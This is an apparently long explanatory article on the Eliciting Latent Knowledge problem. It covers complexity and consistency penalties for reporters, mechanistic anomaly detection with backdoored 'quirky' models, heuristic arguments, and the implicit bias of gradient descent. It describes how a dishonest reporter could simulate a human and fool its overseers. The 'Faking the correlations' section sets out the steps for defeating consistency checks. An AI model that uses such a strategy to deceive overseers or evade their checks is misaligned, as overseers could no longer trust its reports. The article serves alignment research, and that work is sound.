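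One problem with the two-stage scheme is how training divides the parameters between the stages. The calculation requires the first stage to leave out the human and the second to supply it. Christiano measured complexity by the squared distance that parameters move from their initial values. Moving one parameter by 10 in a single stage adds 100 to the complexity, but moving it by 5 in each stage adds only 25 + 25 = 50, so training favours splitting every change evenly between the stages. This incentive disappears if the measure is proportional to distance instead. Hubinger suggests using networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size.

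Hubinger found a more serious problem with the condition itself. Agreement between the heads is only one of many conditions that a model could impose to save bits. A model that predicts human answers could require its world model to predict one part of every training input from another part. This condition takes few bits to state and rules out most wrong world models, so it saves many bits. A model with an honest head could impose the same condition and also require the heads to agree, but a world model that predicts the data so well probably already captures how people use language. Requiring agreement would then rule out few additional world models, so it would save fewer than the 10,000 bits that the honest head adds.

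Requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, might prevent this. But then the condition must make exceptions for questions the human wouldn't understand, because honest answers to those should differ from hers. The second stage can exploit the exceptions by supplying a model of a human who understands nothing. Every question then becomes an exception, so the condition holds automatically. Since this model takes very few bits to describe, the condition saves almost nothing. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the revised scheme, unless developers can specify a large set of basic factual questions without referring to the model of the human, which he thinks may not be very difficult.

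A less extreme version keeps a competent human but changes her so that some complicated event never happens. For example, if she would never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't need to specify what she would say at that age. The specificity penalty has the same problem if its search finds a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen. In each case, a very simple model satisfies the condition because it leaves out the situations that would test it.

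Both methods also use the simplest model that satisfies a condition to estimate how many bits the condition saves. If many models of greater complexity also satisfy the condition, it rules out less and saves fewer bits than estimated. Christiano conjectured that the estimate is wrong by at most a constant factor, but Hubinger notes that there is no proof of this and no estimate of the factor.

### Training a sequence of reporters

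Developers could also use other predictors as steps towards the one they care about. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes from the Alignment Research Center for proposals to train gradually more complex predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, with a reporter for each. The first reporter should be simple. After that, the penalty applies to the change from one reporter to the next:

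R = complexity of the difference between reporter k and reporter k + 1

For a small enough predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, so the first reporter has a good chance of being a translator. Each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, so the translator needs a small update, whereas replacing it with a human simulator would mean adding a whole model of the human.

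In the invented example for the complexity penalty, the translator grows by one bit for every thousand variables. If each predictor has a billion more variables than the last, updating the translator takes 1 million bits per step, while switching to a simulator takes about 100 million. Training would therefore keep the translator well past 90 billion variables, the point where an ordinary complexity penalty starts to favour the simulator. The argument resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because each update needed to keep it honest is small.

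The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track individual cells and another might track gliders, and there may be no natural intermediate between them. A predictor could still move gradually from one to the other by computing both forecasts and averaging them, giving the new one a weight of 1 per cent at first. Its forecasts would change smoothly, but a translator would need a complete second dictionary to read the new representation. If that dictionary takes 500 million bits, adding a 100-million-bit simulator instead is easier. The reporter would then probably translate facts stored in the old way and simulate a human for facts stored in the new way.

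The predictor might itself translate between the two methods, for instance by turning gliders into cells when it needs more detail in one region. The reporter could then use this translation to extend its old dictionary. But the counterexample assumes that translation is more complex than either way of predicting. The predictor may therefore improve its forecasts more by refining the new method with the bits it would have used for translation, until the new method replaces the old one entirely.

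One reader proposed translating from each predictor to the previous one instead of from each predictor to the human. A trained mapping would infer M_{N−1}'s activations from M_N's, and so on down to M₁, the only predictor with a reporter that answers in human terms. A mapping could still go wrong by simulating the smaller predictor instead of translating into its terms, but that simulation would be almost as complex as the larger predictor, so it would have less of an advantage than a simulation of a human. The reader acknowledged that the advantage could return if one predictor in the sequence suddenly made much better use of its extra complexity than the one before.

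## Penalising inconsistent answers

A human simulator makes each answer convincing on its own, regardless of its answers about other scenes. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose running the same predictor on many inputs and penalising a reporter if its answers form a pattern that a human finds implausible, even when each answer looks reasonable.

Suppose a thief tapes a photograph over the camera lens in two scenes with almost the same actions and footage. The edge of the photograph is visible in a corner of the picture in the first scene but lies just outside it in the second. A human simulator reports tampering only in the first scene. Comparing the two answers suggests that the reporter describes tampering only when a human could notice it.

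The proposed algorithm also looks for statistical patterns:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in words, and list its possible values.
2. Sample many inputs, each with some early footage and a sequence of actions, and run the predictor on them.
3. Ask the reporter which value best describes each predicted scene.
4. Count the answers to get a probability for each value.
5. Have a human judge how implausible these probabilities would be if they came from a good predictor and a direct translator. The implausibility is the penalty R.

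Simple tests compare the reporter's conditional probabilities with what people expect. If objects usually stay where they are, the reporter should seldom say that a block is on the table at one moment and on the floor the next. A test can work even if a person knows only that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6, or that one event makes another more likely. Contrast-consistent search, a later method, relies on the even simpler condition that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

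### Tampering and a safe diamond

In Christiano and colleagues' main example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. The SmartVault stops him in 1 per cent of scenes. In another 1 per cent, it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened.

Some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera, so it gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. A human can notice X but doesn't know what it does, so she still gives tampering a probability of 1 per cent. Both the predictor and the human give a successful defence a probability of 1 per cent.

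Treat tampering and a successful defence as independent. The diamond looks safe if either happens, so when X is present its probability of looking safe is

predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51 per cent

human: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 per cent

The direct translator describes tampering in 49 per cent of these scenes, a safe diamond in 1 per cent, and both in 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49 per cent.

The human simulator applies the human's model to the predictor's footage. When the diamond looks safe, the human gives tampering a probability of 1/1.99, or about 50 per cent, and gives a safe diamond the same. She gives both together 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5 per cent. If the simulator answers in proportion to these beliefs, its probability for both, over all the scenes with X, is

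P(both) = P(both, given that the diamond looks safe) × P(the diamond looks safe) = 0.005 × 0.495 = 0.25 per cent

| In scenes with feature X | Direct translator (%) | Human simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and a safe diamond | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Tampering and a stolen diamond | 48.51 | 24.63 |
| No tampering and a safe diamond | 0.51 | 24.63 |
| No tampering and a stolen diamond | 50.49 | 50.49 |
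| All tampering | 49.00 | 24.88 |
| All safe diamonds | 1.00 | 24.88 |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49 | 6.19 |

Tampering and safety are uncorrelated in the translator's answers. The simulator reports the two together about 25 times less often than it would if they were independent, a correlation of about −0.32. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent as the simulator's probability of reporting both, but that figure applies only to scenes where the diamond looks safe. Over all scenes with X, their own method gives 0.25 per cent, which makes the negative correlation slightly stronger than 0.5 per cent would.

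The correlation comes from mixing the human's model with the predictor's. Once the human has one explanation for a safe-looking diamond, she doesn't need the other. Averaged over all the footage she expects, of which only 1.99 per cent shows a safe-looking diamond, her conclusions would give a 0.01 per cent chance that both explanations hold, as independence requires. But the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond 25 times as often, and the simulator uses her model to explain each of those forecasts.

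If the predictor forecast a safe-looking diamond less often than she expects, the simulator's correlation would be positive instead. Developers can tell which sign to penalise by checking how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. They don't need an honest reporter for this, because both reporters describe the footage correctly.

In practice, the true events might also be negatively correlated. For example, the SmartVault might have the resources to defend the diamond or to tamper, but not both. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator would still imply a more negative correlation than the translator whenever the diamond looks safe more often than the human expects. The translator therefore gets a lower penalty, but the human still can't tell which reporter she has, because she doesn't know how strong the true correlation is.

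### Witnesses who can't confer

To pass such checks, a bad reporter would have to consider other inputs before answering about the one it was given. If the developers choose the inputs at random, the reporter can't predict which ones to consider. There are about 10²³ ways to choose ten scenes from only a thousand. Answering honestly might then take less computation than keeping false answers consistent. If so, a speed penalty would favour the translator, which it may not do without these checks.

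Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result about interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may lie. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The verifier therefore can't use the prover to establish any claim that would take more memory than that to check.

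If the verifier instead questions two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the other has been asked, so they need a story that stays consistent across all the questions either might get. They generally can't find one even in exponential time, so honesty is their best strategy for a much wider range of problems. A reporter that answers questions about separate scenes is in a similar position.

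The comparison makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove that it works. In the mathematical setting, the questions are designed so that false answers will probably fail, but humans who compare answers about a vault have no such guarantee.

### Faking the correlations

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent story always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people also rely on other preferences to choose between consistent accounts, such as favouring simple theories that have worked before.

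An older proposal for translating between two models of the world illustrates the problem. It matches states of one model to states of the other so that matched states develop in the same way over time. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that state A looks like state B. This method would match A to B rather than to "a situation in which the sensors look like B", because matching A to B reproduces the human's expectations exactly.

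For the correlation test, a bad reporter could proceed as follows:

1. Simulate the human to get a first set of beliefs about the scene.
2. Find a feature X of the scene and two facts, Y and Z, that human simulation would make too strongly correlated when X is present.
3. Change the beliefs about Y and Z to offset the correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage.
4. Repeat this for enough features and facts that the lower penalty outweighs any loss in accuracy.

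In the tampering example, the reporter could claim both tampering and a safe diamond in about 17 per cent of the scenes where the diamond looks safe, instead of 0.5 per cent, and divide the rest equally between tampering alone and safety alone. It would then report tampering in 28.9 per cent of all scenes with X, safety in 28.9 per cent and both in 8.4 per cent. Since 0.289 × 0.289 is 0.084, the two would look independent, and the reporter would pass the test while calling the diamond safe 29 times as often as the translator does. The human would be undecided about these scenes, so they aren't in the training set and no label contradicts the new answers.

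A reporter could even overcompensate for the correlation and look more consistent than the translator. The translator won't always get the lowest possible penalty anyway, because humans are wrong about some of the correlations they expect. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this is fatal to approaches based on consistency.

Most of the computation needed to fake consistency depends on the human's model, so it is small compared with translation if the predictor is large enough. The exception is finding out which way to change the answers, which requires determining whether the human expects a safe-looking diamond too often or too rarely when X is present. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several inputs that have X, which could take more computation than translating.

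The counterexample avoids this with an *intermediate model*, larger than the human's but far smaller than the predictor. If the human's net has N variables, the intermediate model might have 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can find her mistakes without running the predictor. At one step per variable, a million runs of the intermediate model take 2 million × N steps, while a translator that reads one in every thousand of the predictor's variables takes 1 billion × N, or 500 times as many.

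A reader of the 2021 report questioned whether such a small model could find enough of the mistakes. It might detect an attack that corrupts memory in a known way but not a stranger one, and the human could run her checks on scenes that involve the stranger attack. The reporter would fail those checks and the translator would pass. A co-author replied that a reporter needs only a rough idea of how far the predictor and the human disagree. He expected the most suspicious correlations to come from their largest disagreements, which a model of size 2N would probably also detect. The reporter could be slightly less consistent than the translator and still score better overall because it is faster and simpler.

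The reply depends on how knowledge is spread across models of different sizes, and neither side had evidence about this. The author also conceded that if a check always gave the translator the lowest expected penalty, it wouldn't be clear how to extend the counterexample, though he suspected that someone could. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument far from watertight. They think some consistency check might give translation a large speed advantage, but nobody has described such a check.

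### Nearly identical worlds

Sam Marks won a prize in the 2022 contest for a check that doesn't require knowing any probabilities. It penalises a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and is the first to fit between two frames of the video. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The simulator's answer changes from the diamond being missing in the first nine attempts to it being there in the tenth. The simulator infers events from the footage, and a slight difference in the footage can completely change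 which events best explain it, even though a small change in events changes the footage only slightly.

For a question with a numerical answer r(z), such as an object's position, one could write the penalty as the average, over pairs of nearby latent states z and z′, of

|r(z) − r(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖

Developers could limit it to questions whose answers humans expect to vary continuously, such as the positions and orientations of objects.

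Penalising inconsistency can count against the translator, because two latent states can be close together and describe very different worlds. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" into "the diamond is in the room" changes very little of the latent state, but the translator has to reverse its answer and so gets a large penalty. The simulator's answers depend only on the footage and may change less.

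Developers could try to make the predictor learn a representation in which similar worlds have similar latent states, for example by requiring the footage or the passage of time to be continuous in that representation. It isn't clear that such a representation exists. The world also contains abrupt changes. A ball that rolls slightly faster may get over a ridge instead of rolling back, so a continuous change in its momentum can cause a jump in its position a few seconds later. The Center found no definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably more continuous than the simulator.

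### Why the answers are consistent

A reporter can pass any test of its answers if it can work out which answers will pass. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. In 2021 this was probably the approach they were most excited about, though they admitted it was vague.

The human expects a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to usually still be there at minute 11. The predictor must have some internal structure that keeps diamonds in place, and the translator's answers meet this expectation because they reveal that structure. The simulator's answers also meet it, but because the simulator searches for an account of the footage that fits what the human expects.

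Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean roughly a way of verifying that the predictor and reporter together probably have some property. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking the results. A better reason might be that a large weight connects two neurons, one representing the diamond's presence at minute 10 and the other its presence at minute 11. Training would search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and the penalty would apply to the reason.

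One option is to prefer models whose consistency has a simple explanation. The translator's consistency might follow from local facts about the predictor, like the weight between the two neurons. Explaining the simulator's consistency would require showing why the predicted footage has certain correlations, and then why human inference from it gives consistent beliefs. But with a large enough predictor, an explanation that involves the translator's whole dictionary could also be long, so this option may face the same difficulty as the complexity penalty.

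Developers could instead prefer reasons for consistency that rely on facts about the predictor over those that rely on facts about the reporter. This would be hard for a cheating reporter to get around, because its consistency would often result from its own reasoning about what training rewards. This preference is closer to the original intuition, but nobody knows how to define it.

Christiano and colleagues think a third option may have a better philosophical basis. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. By Bayes' rule,

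odds of H after finding the reason = odds of H before × P(reason, if H is true) / P(reason, for a random reporter)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of H start at one to a million. If a reason is a billion times more likely under H than for a random reporter, the odds become a thousand to one in favour. But if the reason includes a search for consistent stories, consistency is hardly evidence for H, because the search would make the reporter consistent whether or not it matched the two models correctly. The likelihood ratio is also hard to calculate, because its denominator is how often a random reporter would have such a reason, and estimating that requires a theory of what reasons are.

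### Detecting an abnormal reason

Within a year, the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on the reasons behind a model's outputs. Christiano's post for the Center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), applied the idea directly to the predictor's forecasts. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They then use the predictor's weights and the distribution of inputs to explain why it forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those scenes. For a new scene with the same forecast, they check whether that explanation still applies. If it doesn't, the forecast is a *mechanistic anomaly*. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way.

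Suppose the normal explanation for the picture staying the same between frames is that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement and so reflect light in the same way. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber chose a fake that looks like the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the normal explanation, because that explanation relies on the arrangement surviving small disturbances, and a swap is a very large one.

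The method needs a way to divide a forecast among its possible reasons. In the simplest case, N separate reasons produce a safe-looking diamond with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they prepare the data carefully enough to be confident that bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the cases. They call a set of reasons S plausibly good if

sum of pₖ for the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

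They then reject a new scene if any plausibly good set fails to explain its safe-looking diamond.

In an invented example, nobody tries to steal the diamond in 80 per cent of scenes, the SmartVault stops a robber in 15 per cent, and someone tampers with the camera in 0.01 per cent. The diamond looks safe in all of these scenes and in no others, and ε is 0.1 per cent. A set that leaves out the tampering scenes covers 99.99 per cent of the scenes where the diamond looks safe, so it is plausibly good, and developers reject any new scene that depends on tampering. A set that leaves out the stopped robberies covers only 84 per cent. Every plausibly good set therefore includes the stopped robberies, and developers accept new scenes like them.

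But if the training data contained almost no robberies, a set without the successful defences would also be plausibly good. The developers would then reject a clever new defence along with the tampering. This severely limits the method, because the owner wants a capable AI so that it can protect the diamond in ways that aren't in the training data.

Christiano's suggested solution uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. However the diamond is kept safe, its presence affects both the camera and the plate, whereas tampering affects them by other routes. Developers could therefore look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and treat that point as "the diamond is safe". A new defence still affects the readings through that point, while tampering bypasses it. Whether this works depends on how explanations are defined, so the Center put the idea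 aside until it had a definition.

The method also depends on which sets of reasons count as candidates. If developers could divide the cases however they liked, they could always construct a plausibly good set that left out the new scene, so they would have to reject everything.

### Telling mechanisms apart in practice

Christiano suggested testing detectors on existing models, which he thought offered hard cases of anomaly detection but not hard cases of ELK. One test is to train a model with a *backdoor*, an alternative behaviour that certain inputs trigger. The detector is given only clean examples and has to recognise an input that activates the backdoor.

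Other tests use mechanisms that nobody planted. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it knows the answer but is portraying a character who doesn't. A detector given many examples of one mechanism should flag cases of the other, even though the text doesn't show the difference. This is close to the original ELK problem.

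EleutherAI, an open research group, trained language models that make the distinction artificially clear. The models answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and use an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". A detector has to recognise the unreliable behaviour without labelled examples of it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), researchers tried many ways to score how far a model's internal features differed from those in the training environment. Some detectors separated the two behaviours well on some tasks, but none did so across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that detectors might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need further advances.

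These detectors measure differences in activations and don't explain how a forecast arises, so the results provide little evidence about whether explanations would work better. They do show that a simple substitute for an explanation isn't reliable, even when researchers have deliberately trained two distinct behaviours into a model.

### Heuristic arguments

The theoretical programme needs a definition of "explanation". Mathematical proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make it predict that a diamond will stay in place. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, explores a weaker standard called a *heuristic argument*. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are independent, and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection.

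If the pixels in successive frames were independent, the chance of seeing the same diamond in each would be tiny. An argument that the predictor stores the diamond's position and reuses it explains the forecasts to the extent that it raises the estimate of that chance towards how often the predictor actually forecasts a stable diamond. According to Filan's (2023) introduction to an interview with Xu, the researchers hoped that formalising this kind of reasoning would let them define mechanistic anomalies mathematically.

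*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and puts it "mostly on the back burner". According to this account, by 2026 nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic.

The Center now concentrates on *mechanistic estimation*, which means predicting a model's average behaviour from its structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. In one example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 200, a sampling estimate is 200/1,000, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimate assumes that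 scores are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it counts each unchecked number as zero and gives 200/2³⁰, about 0.0000002. Even if scores did tend to be positive, the estimate would rise only once someone supplied an argument for why. The same caution would apply to a reporter that had answered correctly in every scene so far.

The Center's guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. For simple networks called multilayer perceptrons, the researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Gradient descent also creates structure in trained networks, and according to the account, the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find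 such structure and use it in an estimate.

Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he described its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he gives less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Someone replying on the Center's behalf below the post wrote that the Center can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

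Christiano still expects explanations to help define a training loss based on the causes of the patterns humans observe, as proposed in 2022, though the Center hasn't worked on this much recently. In the meantime, a good explanation of a model could let developers estimate how likely an investigation is to find something badly wrong. According to the reply in the discussion, this estimate would miss an AI takeover that no investigation could detect. To cover that case, developers would still need a way to refer to the causes of their observations, not just the observations themselves.

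## What gradient descent prefers without an added penalty

Even without a penalty, training is more likely to reach some reporters than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Developers may not need a penalty if this bias favours the direct translator, but if it favours the human simulator, a penalty has to overcome it. Researchers have proved what the bias is for some simple models. For larger networks they have theories, tested mostly on small image and logic problems.

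### Maximum margin

The clearest result concerns logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "Yes" if the total is positive and "No" if it is negative. A dataset is *linearly separable* if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. There are then infinitely many such choices. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves which one gradient descent approaches.

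The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the classifier's output, with its sign reversed if the correct answer is "No". This loss gets closer to zero as u grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger for as long as it runs. Only their direction affects the answers. Let x stand for an example's features, again with their signs reversed if the correct answer is "No". After t steps, the weights are approximately

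w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

where ŵ is the shortest vector of weights for which ŵ · x ≥ 1 on every training example. This is the *maximum-margin* solution. It puts the boundary between "Yes" and "No" as far as possible from the nearest training example.

The result follows from the exponential in the loss. An example with u = 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step as one with u = 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of each step, and the boundary moves away from them until it can't move away from one without approaching another. The proof works for any starting weights if the steps are small enough and the slope of the loss falls off exponentially.

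Soudry and colleagues compare this with an older result about explicit penalties. If developers add a squared-norm penalty to the logistic loss and shrink its weight toward zero, the best classifier also approaches the maximum-margin solution. Gradient descent with no penalty therefore leads to the same solution as extremely light weight decay. For a linear reporter, a control run with λ = 0 would still have the bias that the developers meant to remove.

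### Two features that agree in training

Suppose a linear reporter reads two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't. The second is 5 if the footage shows a diamond and −5 if it doesn't. In every training scene the footage is accurate, so the input is (1, 5) when the answer is "Yes" and (−1, −5) when it is "No". After the sign change, both give x = (1, 5), and the maximum-margin solution is the shortest (w₁, w₂) for which

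w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1

The weights are (1/26, 5/26). If the diamond is safe but the footage shows an empty pedestal, the input is (1, −5) and the output is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26. The reporter answers "No", which matches the footage. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture, the input is (−1, 5), the output is 24/26, and the reporter answers "Yes".

Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. The second weight therefore grows five times as fast as the first, and it multiplies a number five times as large, so the second feature contributes 25 times as much to the output.

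Gradient descent has a definite preference, but it depends on the scale of the features, not on which feature the developers intended. If the predictor had recorded the diamond's presence as 10 or −10, the weights would be (0.08, 0.04). The output for a safe diamond and an empty picture would then be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the reporter would correctly answer "Yes". In a reporter that is a linear layer on a frozen predictor, the features are the predictor's activations. Their sizes depend on how the predictor stores information, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the activations that track the diamond are larger than those that track the picture.

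The solution that training favours also depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights (L2), while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights (L1). *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) cites a 2024 result showing that a version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, approaches the solution whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible (L∞).

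This can reverse an answer. Suppose that ten features of size 1 record whether the diamond is in the room, and one feature of size 5 records whether it appears in the footage. All eleven agree in training. The table gives the weights each method approaches, and its output when the diamond is in the room but missing from the footage.

| Method | Weight on each small feature | Weight on the large feature | Output | Answer |
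|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (L2) | 1/35 | 5/35 | −15/35 | No |
| Coordinate descent (L1) | 0 | 1/5 | −1 | No |
| Adam (L∞) | 1/15 | 1/15 | 5/15 | Yes |

Adam spreads the weight evenly, so ten small features together outweigh a large one. But the 2024 result is for Adam without its *stability constant*, a small number that prevents division by zero. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that when this constant eventually becomes much larger than the quantity it is added to, Adam behaves much like gradient descent. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit. According to the survey of earlier work in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), its exact form maximises a different margin, based on the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector.

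### How far the proofs reach

Training approaches the theorem's limit very slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If a thousand steps bring the direction within a certain distance, halving that distance takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion. Real training stops long before this, so its result can still depend on where it started.

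Some of the theory extends to deeper models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved a maximum-margin result for linear networks of any depth, and showed that it fails for losses that fall off too slowly. The known result is weaker for homogeneous non-linear networks, in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by some power of that factor. Any direction that the parameters settle into satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but solutions with smaller margins can satisfy them too. A translator and a simulator could both satisfy these conditions, and the theorem wouldn't determine which one training finds.

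The margin in these networks also depends on the parameter norm, so maximising it, like applying weight decay, disfavours a reporter that needs many copies of one simple routine.

### The volume account

Another line of research looks at networks before training. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Picking the parameters at random may produce some functions far more often than others, because those functions take up a larger volume of parameter space. On the *volume account*, training tends to find these functions for the same reason.

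Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random parameters produce each function in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A few functions appeared again and again, whereas even ten billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. They fitted a curve to the frequencies and estimated that the most likely function is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least likely.

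The common functions were also simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes f, K(f) is an estimate of the description length of f's outputs, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The bound implies that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple, but it doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions.

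To connect this with training, Valle Pérez and colleagues made what they called an informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, samples almost uniformly from the parameters that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, stopped when it classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. They did this about a million times from different random starts. They then used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network, to estimate how often networks with random parameters that fit the training data would give each set of answers.

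A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, but the same few tens of sets made up 90 per cent of the results under each method. The 913 sets that both methods found accounted for 97.70 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. The match was roughly as good for several other optimisers, network types and datasets.

The match between the random samples and the trained networks was much worse when the researchers randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. Sets of answers that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the random samples but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the random samples. This is probably because random labels made the volumes of the competing functions more equal. Volume predicts the outcome of training well when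 the differences in volume are enormous, but the optimiser's path has more influence when they are smaller.

These experiments did not change the bias towards simplicity itself, so some other property of the networks might have made them generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used a ten-layer network with the tanh activation function, which limits each neuron's output to between −1 and 1. Drawing such a network's random weights from a wider distribution weakens its bias towards simple functions. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, training both networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then testing them on the other 64.

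With a standard deviation of 1, the networks did much better on simple target functions and usually learned functions that were slightly too simple. With a standard deviation of 8, they usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

The second network still favoured simple functions strongly, and its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But this wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the total for each level grows as 2^(K/2), so a complexity of 100 is about a trillion times as likely as a complexity of 20. Mingard and colleagues found that the first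 network was close to the point where the factors cancel, and that SGD could not make up for the second network's weaker bias.

### Why good generalisation doesn't settle the choice

Results like these help to explain why large networks do well on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training set. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that long-standing theory already covers this. He describes the preference for simplicity as a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the model can represent a very wide range of functions but favours the simpler ones among those that fit the data. That theory includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on the error on new examples based on how probable the model's functions were before training.

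Valle Pérez and colleagues used a bound of this kind. If random parameters fit all m training labels with probability P, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected error ε of a network sampled from those that fit satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

In an invented example with 10,000 training labels and δ = 0.01, the expected error is at most 6.8 per cent if one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fits all the labels. With no bias towards any particular labelling, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would fit, and the bound would be about 50 per cent, the error rate of random guessing.

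However, the bound covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The translator and the simulator have the same error on that distribution, so the bound applies equally to both. The million training runs have the same limitation. Two networks count as the same function there if they give the same answers on the 100 test images, whatever they do elsewhere, so a translator and a simulator tested on ordinary scenes would count as one function.

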